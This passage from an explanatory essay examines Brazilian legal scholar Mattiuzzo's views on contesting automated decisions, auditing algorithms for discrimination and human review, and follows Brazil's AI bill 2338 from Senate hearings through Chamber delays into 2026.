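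A Brazilian in this position could not use the consumer code or the credit law. She could request the questionnaire and her classification under the Public Information Access Act, but the authorities might refuse to reveal how the system reached its result. Polish officials objected that people who knew the questions in advance would adapt their answers. The constitutional claim would be simpler than one against a lender, since the right to equality undoubtedly binds the state, but Mattiuzzo found it difficult to predict how a Brazilian court would rule.

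Article 20 covers only solely automated decisions, so it might not apply to a case like Poland's, where officials could change the profile the computer suggested. They did so in only 0.58% of cases, which could mean that they approved profiles without thinking or that the profiles were rarely wrong. The inconsistent interviews give reason to doubt the second explanation. Under EU guidelines, human oversight counts only if it is meaningful and the person responsible has the authority and competence to change the decision. Mattiuzzo notes that Brazilian law left this question open. If courts read "solely" literally, a company or public office could escape Article 20 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes.

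A similar problem arose in the United States, where a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years after a program called COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend. As Mendes and Mattiuzzo recount, his lawyers objected that the defence could not see how the program reached its assessment. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge had not relied on the program alone.

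### Whether automation itself violates human dignity

In *Let the algorithm decide*, an article published in April 2021, Mattiuzzo argues against treating automation itself as a legal wrong, although doing so would make these decisions simpler to contest. She finds it imprecise to call algorithmic decisions unlawful either because they rely on profiles or because they replace human analysis, as some critics do. She argues that profiles are generalisations, which legal systems widely accept, and that algorithms can make many decisions based on generalisations adequately without human intervention.

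Mattiuzzo argues that a decision does not violate human dignity merely because a program made it. She bases this partly on Article 6, IX and Article 20 of the LGPD, and their wording supports her. Article 6, IX prohibits illicit or abusive discrimination, which covers only some uses of profiles. Article 20 lets people seek review of a decision already made by automated means, which would be odd if such decisions were unlawful in themselves. She would rather ask whether a system discriminates and whether someone can be held accountable for how it decides.

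She applies the argument to the Covid-19 pandemic. She cites a Brazilian newspaper report that algorithms could help allocate intensive care beds, and news that the US civil rights office had rejected rationing care by disability or age. Doctors choosing between patients would also have to generalise, for example about how age affects survival, so having a doctor decide would not remove the risk of discrimination. She also cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an American health program that used the cost of care as a measure of need. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on them. The program measured the wrong thing, and a doctor who trusted the score would have repeated the mistake.

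In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Human Dignity*, Sauthier is more concerned with dignity and argues that AI can reduce people to objects. In Sauthier's view, AI's results seem beyond question because they appear logical, which encourages people to give up their own judgement, and lost opportunities and obstacles to justice then damage their self-determination. Mattiuzzo's two questions cover much of this, since a person who can obtain reasons and challenge the result has less cause to treat it as unquestionable. They do not cover the objection that a person should make some decisions, such as who gets the last hospital bed, even when the program is accurate and fair. Answering that objection would require showing which decisions belong to people and why, and generalisation alone does not settle this.

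### Publishing an algorithm or testing it

Mendes and Mattiuzzo describe the dispute over how to hold algorithms to account. The American law professors Frank Pasquale and Danielle Citron argue that people should be able to see all the data held about them for credit scoring, and that the public should be able to inspect how scoring systems work, including their code. They think the threat to human dignity justifies this openness and see little evidence that it would reduce innovation.

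Joshua Kroll and colleagues give four reasons why transparency is not enough:

- It may be impossible or undesirable. National security can justify secrecy, and people who know exactly how a system detects fraud can avoid detection.
- Even published code may not reveal whether a program behaves properly, unless its designers built it so that others could check it.
- Some programs use chance. Anyone can read the code of a lottery, but running it again produces different numbers, so the code cannot prove that the original draw was honest.
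- Systems that learn can change over time, and reading the code will not properly explain how they behave.

These objections affect credit scoring to different degrees. The lottery problem hardly matters if a lender gives the same score to the same application. The fear of manipulation matters more, though a borrower who raises her score by paying bills on time is doing what the lender wants. The objections about checking and learning are the hardest to answer, because a borrower may be unable to interpret a published model, and the model may be out of date within months. But none of the four objections is a good reason to stop her from seeing her own data. Pasquale and Citron are closer to Kroll than the dispute suggests, since they want technical experts at the US Federal Trade Commission to test scoring systems for bias.

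An auditor can detect discrimination without understanding every line of code. Suppose an auditor sends a lender's program 1,000 pairs of invented applications. The two applications in each pair are identical except that one comes from a rich district and the other from a poor one. If the program accepts the application from the rich district and refuses the other in 200 pairs, the address changed the decision in those pairs. If the program uses chance, the auditor can run each pair many times and compare acceptance rates. The auditor can repeat the test whenever the model changes and keep the lender's methods confidential.

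Sunstein and colleagues see an advantage in algorithms over human decision-makers because, with proper safeguards, investigators can test how a program's decision changes when the facts change. A loan officer cannot reliably say what she would have done if the same applicant had lived elsewhere, but investigators can run the program again with a different address.

Audits have limits too. Invented applications may miss combinations that occur among real customers, and the EU's data protection regulation restricts the use of the racial data an auditor would need to compare groups. An audit also requires someone with the power and resources to carry it out. Edwards and Veale fear that a right to transparency could become an empty formality, as consent often has, and they favor giving agencies more power to oversee algorithms. In Brazil, oversight depends heavily on the ANPD, and Mattiuzzo warned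 in 2019 that loose enforcement would harm both individuals and companies.

### What makes human review useful

Mendes and Mattiuzzo want people to have a central role whichever tools the law adopts, and they do not choose between transparency and auditing. That role starts with the design of the system. Developers should learn to anticipate its effects on people, and diverse teams are less likely to build in society's biases. Companies should also test a system's effects before using it on real cases.

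They also say that the reviewer must understand the algorithmic process and be able to change the decision. Ideally, she should also prompt a check of whether the system needs correcting, especially if the same result is likely to recur. The Polish officials could change a profile, but this did little to help the unemployed if the officials did not know when the profile was wrong.

The article appeared at the end of 2019, after Congress had let the veto stand, so its authors were asking for more than the law required. Their request is compatible with Mattiuzzo's later argument that algorithms can make many decisions alone, because a lender can automate thousands of ordinary applications and still have a trained employee examine the ones that people contest. The cost depends on how many applicants ask for review, which the lender could reduce by explaining its refusals properly from the start.

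The last condition matters most for people who never complain. If the reviewer approves the woman's loan but leaves the program unchanged, it will keep refusing her neighbours. In a student monograph on automated decisions in health care, Rocha concludes that Article 20 does not seem able to ensure that organisations correct such problems throughout the system or prevent them during development. A company could address this by recording why its reviewers overturn decisions and retesting the program when the same reason keeps appearing. The ANPD could then ask for those records in an audit.

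## How Mattiuzzo judged Brazil's AI bill

Brazil still has no general law on artificial intelligence. The main proposal is Bill 2338 (PL 2338/2023), which Mattiuzzo discussed before a Senate committee on 26 October 2023. She spoke for Ibrac, the competition and trade institute, so her remarks state its position, which may differ from her own in some details.

### From principles to rights and duties

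An earlier bill, PL 21/2020, came to the Senate from the Chamber of Deputies. Its ten articles defined AI, listed aims and principles, and left detailed rules to the agencies that already regulate each sector. In 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists to prepare a fuller text. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, Mattiuzzo's co-author, was its rapporteur. Bill 2338 adopted much of the commission's draft, according to Senator Eduardo Gomes's report on the bill in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024).

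*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) required providers to classify the risk of every AI system before selling it or putting it to use. The bill banned a few uses, such as subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves. It listed 14 high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, health care and the courts, and gave companies heavier duties for these, such as assessing the algorithm's impact. A separate chapter gave people affected by AI systems the right to know they were dealing with one, to have its decisions explained, to contest them, to ask for human review and to be free from discrimination.

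Mattiuzzo's testimony in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023) amounts to asking whether a proposed AI law follows a national strategy, whether it creates specific rights and duties or only states principles, whether the duties vary with risk, and whether the rights do too.

### Strategy before rules

Mattiuzzo told the senators that many of the countries Brazil was looking to had discussed strategy before regulation, or alongside it. Canada began in 2017, the EU had a coordinated plan from 2018, South Korea followed in 2019, and the United States published a report in 2021. Brazil had an AI strategy too, but she thought the country still had to decide how to position itself, especially in industrial policy and technology development. Ibrac worried that the Senate would write detailed rules without knowing which national goals they should serve.

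Cynthia Picolo, who runs the internet policy laboratory Lapin, answered a version of this argument at the same hearing. She said that creating opportunities is a job for public policy, and that the bill already helped innovators by providing for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

Mattiuzzo's dates show that other governments planned first, but not that planning first improved their laws. A strategy would help the Senate decide, for example, how much relief to give start-ups. It matters less for the right to an explanation, because someone wrongly refused a loan needs an explanation whatever the country's industrial policy.

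She described two camps on whether the law should set out principles or specific rules. One held that Brazil should state broad objectives for now because it lacked a developed strategy. The other wanted specific rights and duties to guide how the technology developed. Ibrac did not choose between them, but asked that the law match the country's wider aims if the Senate chose specific rules.

Others at the hearing did take sides. Adriana Rollo, of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, wanted a more flexible law based on principles. Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the council that oversees Brazil's public prosecutors, wondered whether it would be better to wait for harm to occur, since law usually follows disputes. Fernanda Rodrigues, research coordinator at the internet research institute Iris, said that AI was already harming people and that principles alone would not be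 enough. Estela Aranha, the justice ministry's special adviser on digital rights, thought that nearly everyone agreed on the principles and that the difficulty was getting developers to follow them. Brazil's experience with the LGPD supports her, because that law's ban on "abusive" discrimination works much like a principle and leaves someone refused a loan unsure what they have to prove.

### Duties that grow with risk

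Ibrac fully supported duties that increase with risk. Mattiuzzo said that a general AI law covers many sectors and very different systems, so it makes sense for a company's obligations to depend on what its system does or was designed to do.

Several speakers accepted the idea but thought the bill measured risk badly. Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, said its drafters had not followed the usual steps of risk analysis, such as collecting data and choosing an assessment model. She thought the bill was motivated by fear. She also argued that risk belongs to an activity, not to a whole field such as health or banking.

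One of Rollo's examples was a Brazilian start-up's system that reads test results and medical reports to shorten the time between a breast cancer diagnosis and the start of treatment. She said the bill would call it high-risk merely because it was used in health care. Article 17 supports her claim, since it covers "applications in the area of health" without further limits. Her other example was a robot that crosses fields looking for pests, which she feared might count as an autonomous vehicle. That is less convincing, because the same article includes autonomous vehicles only when their use could endanger people's physical safety.

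Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, proposed another measure, under which the law would be stricter the more a system takes over a human decision. A phone assistant that recommends a restaurant because the restaurant paid would face no special rules, since the user still chooses where to eat, but a robot that operates on a patient would face strict ones. He added that a system need not always outperform people. He would rather send a robot with a 50% success rate to defuse a bomb than an expert with a 90% rate, because if the robot failed, only a machine would be destroyed.

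Parentoni's measure is simple, but it would exempt many of the systems that worry Mattiuzzo. Polish officials formally made each decision about an unemployed person's profile, but they almost always accepted the one a program proposed. A law that considered only who made the final decision would have treated the program much like the restaurant recommendation.

### The same rights for any system

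Mattiuzzo's main objection, on the fourth question, was that the bill graded companies' duties by risk but gave affected people the same rights at every level of risk, with no guidance on how to adapt them. She called this a "disconnection". She added that, as far as she knew, no other country had created specific rights for people affected by AI.

Mattiuzzo said the reason for having these rights was largely the risk of discrimination. AI systems work by recognising patterns. Her first example was facial recognition, where systems trained mainly on pictures of white Western men had failed to recognise Black people as people or had mistaken one person for another. People already know to look for this kind of failure because they know that race can be a ground for unlawful discrimination.

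Other patterns look random. Mattiuzzo mentioned a well-known graph showing that, from 1999 to 2009, the number of people who drowned each year after falling into a swimming pool closely tracked the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in. Statisticians call this a spurious correlation. A person can see the coincidence, but a program may treat the pattern as meaningful unless someone has trained it to separate relevant information from irrelevant. If a program uses such a pattern to decide who gets a loan or a job, it may exclude people for no good reason.

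Such coincidences are hard to avoid when a program has a lot of data. If a lender tests 1,000 facts about its customers that have nothing to do with repayment, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by luck. If the lender tests those 50 again on new customers, two or three will probably still pass.

Mattiuzzo's opponents could also use this example. If nobody can predict which coincidence a program will pick up, nobody can be sure in advance that a system is harmless. A right to an explanation helps people find mistakes that the original risk assessment missed, and a law that gives this right only to people affected by high-risk systems leaves all other systems without that check.

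Aranha defended the single list of rights on different grounds. Rights are general, she argued, and the level of risk changes only how much a company must do to respect them. For example, a system that assigns workers their jobs and pay must let them find out what they will earn for a task, while other systems can meet the same duty of transparency by doing less. The EU's draft AI Act had no list of rights, but she said Brazil needed one because it lacked a set of rights equivalent to those the EU's data protection regulation already gave people, such as human review. The final EU act, adopted in 2024, does include a right to an explanation, but only for certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

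Aranha and Mattiuzzo disagreed less than it seemed. Mattiuzzo had complained that the bill did not say how the rights should adapt to different risks, and Aranha agreed that they should adapt. But the bill gave companies little guidance on how to adapt them.

Rodrigues agreed that regulation should be based on risk, but wanted the definition of risk to be based on Brazil's own history. She cited studies showing that AI can be especially harmful to Black people, who with mixed-race Brazilians make up more than half the population. She wanted to ban predictive policing and the use of facial recognition in policing. She also recommended a technical note by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023), a network of digital rights groups. The note presents regulation as essential to keep AI from perpetuating structural discrimination. By her account, the note would also ban credit scoring systems.

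Mattiuzzo used facial recognition to illustrate what happens when training data leave people out, a problem that better data could partly correct. Rodrigues argued that racism runs through Brazil's policing and criminal justice, so her case for banning facial recognition does not depend on its error rate. The 2023 bill allowed live facial recognition in public places for policing only if a specific federal law permitted it and a judge authorised it, and only to prosecute more serious crimes, catch offenders in the act, or find victims and missing people.

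### The seat-belt reply

Members of the public had sent in questions about whether regulation would hold back innovation. Mattiuzzo replied that Ibrac took this concern seriously, but that it was "a bit fallacious", and perhaps simplistic, to treat the two as completely incompatible. A seat belt requirement restricts carmakers and costs them money, yet people now accept that it makes sense. She said the difficulty is finding rules that do not create insurmountable problems for innovators.

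The seat belt example refutes the claim that any limit on innovation is bad, but it cannot show that a particular AI rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The benefits of a right to an explanation, which applies to thousands of different products, are harder to measure than those of a seat belt, which engineers can test in a crash. Rodrigues went further than Mattiuzzo and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one, because clear rules give companies legal certainty.

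### What the 2023 bill provided

The bill that Pacheco filed partly supports Mattiuzzo's objection. None of its rights depended on a system's risk level, but some depended on how a decision affected the person:

- The rights to information before using a system (Article 7) and to an explanation (Article 8) applied to anyone affected. The company had to explain free of charge, in language the person could understand, within 15 days, which it could extend once.
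- The rights to contest a result (Article 9) and to ask for human review (Article 10) applied only if the result had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests.
- A human had to make the final decision (Article 11) if the result could be irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical safety.
- The ban on discrimination (Article 12) covered every system, but allowed companies to treat people differently for reasons that were demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate.

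So in practice, the rights were not quite the same for every system. Companies' duties under the bill depended on the type of system, while several of the rights depended on how the system affected the individual. For example, a spam filter is a low-risk system, but if it hides a job offer, the effect on the applicant may be serious. A test based on effects could help that applicant even though one based on the system's risk level would not.

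Her objection is strongest when applied to the right to an explanation, which had no threshold. Gomes's report lists everyday uses of AI that pose no significant risk, such as spelling correction and computer opponents in games. Read literally, Article 8 would have let someone playing cards against a computer demand an explanation of its moves. Carlos Affonso de Souza, speaking for the internet association Abranet, said that the phrase "person affected by AI systems" suggests an unusual situation, even though everyone will soon be affected many times a day. The Senate could have solved much of this problem by extending the threshold in Articles 9 and 10 to explanations, without tying any right to a list of high-risk systems.

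These rights would have helped the well-paid woman whom a lender refuses because she lives in a poor district. Unlike Article 20 of the LGPD, the bill covered recommendations and predictions, so a lender could not have avoided a challenge by having an employee approve the program's result. It restored the human review that Brazil had dropped in 2019, except where a company could prove that such review was impossible. It let people contest conclusions that failed to take proper account of their individual characteristics, which is almost exactly her complaint. Because the bill defined discrimination by "purpose or effect", she would not have had to show that the lender meant to discriminate.

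### What the Senate approved

By May 2024 the committee had a new draft. The consumer organisation Idec (2024) took the opposite position to Ibrac, arguing that the law should guarantee transparency, information and explanations for all systems, regardless of risk. It also objected that the draft did not list credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Gomes's report of June 2024 kept the rights of affected people and the risk-based regulation of companies. He added rules on AI-generated content and on protecting workers, gave sector regulators a larger role and shortened the list of high-risk biometric systems. He rejected Senator Carlos Viana's proposal to take away the future authority's power to update the list of high-risk uses.

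The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record, names four senators who voted against it. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the text had received nearly 200 amendments and that the rules for each system would depend on its level of risk. According to Congresso em Foco, high-risk systems are those that could adversely affect people or groups.

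The approved version appears to grade the rights by risk as well. It seems to give everyone the rights to information, privacy and freedom from unlawful discrimination, and to reserve explanation, contestation and human review for people affected by high-risk systems. If so, it removes most of the mismatch Mattiuzzo described. It is unclear whether her testimony led to the change. Gomes said he had heard from many groups, often with opposing views, and attributed his June revisions to other bills and senators' amendments. Her testimony was about the 2023 text, so it does not show whether she would approve of this solution.

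Grading the rights this way makes the list of high-risk uses much more important. In 2023, a dispute over whether credit scoring belonged on the list was mainly about the lender's duties. Once the rights to an explanation and human review depend on the list, a refused borrower has them under the AI law only if credit scoring is on it. Viana had also proposed removing credit scoring from the list. If the final law leaves it out, the woman in the example would have to rely on the LGPD, which does not guarantee her a human reviewer.

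### Waiting for the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. The Chamber can amend it, but any amendments must go back to the Senate, which gives the two houses a reason to agree on a text first. In November 2025, CGI.br, the committee that steers internet governance in Brazil, urged the deputies to keep and strengthen the risk categories, the duties attached to them and the provisions on explanation.

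In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. According to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wanted Congress to prioritise incentives for data centres but ruled out putting them in the AI bill. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July the vote had been delayed until after the October elections.

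A separate bill for consumers who deal with AI may give Brazilians some of the same rights. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that the science and technology committee approved it in June. The bill includes human review of automated decisions and audits to combat algorithmic discrimination.

On 1 October the deputies were still discussing Bill 2338, with 37 proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 3 December, the day the Chamber passed the digital markets bill, Ribeiro was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a panel on the legal aspects of AI, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026). There was still no report of a vote on his own bill.
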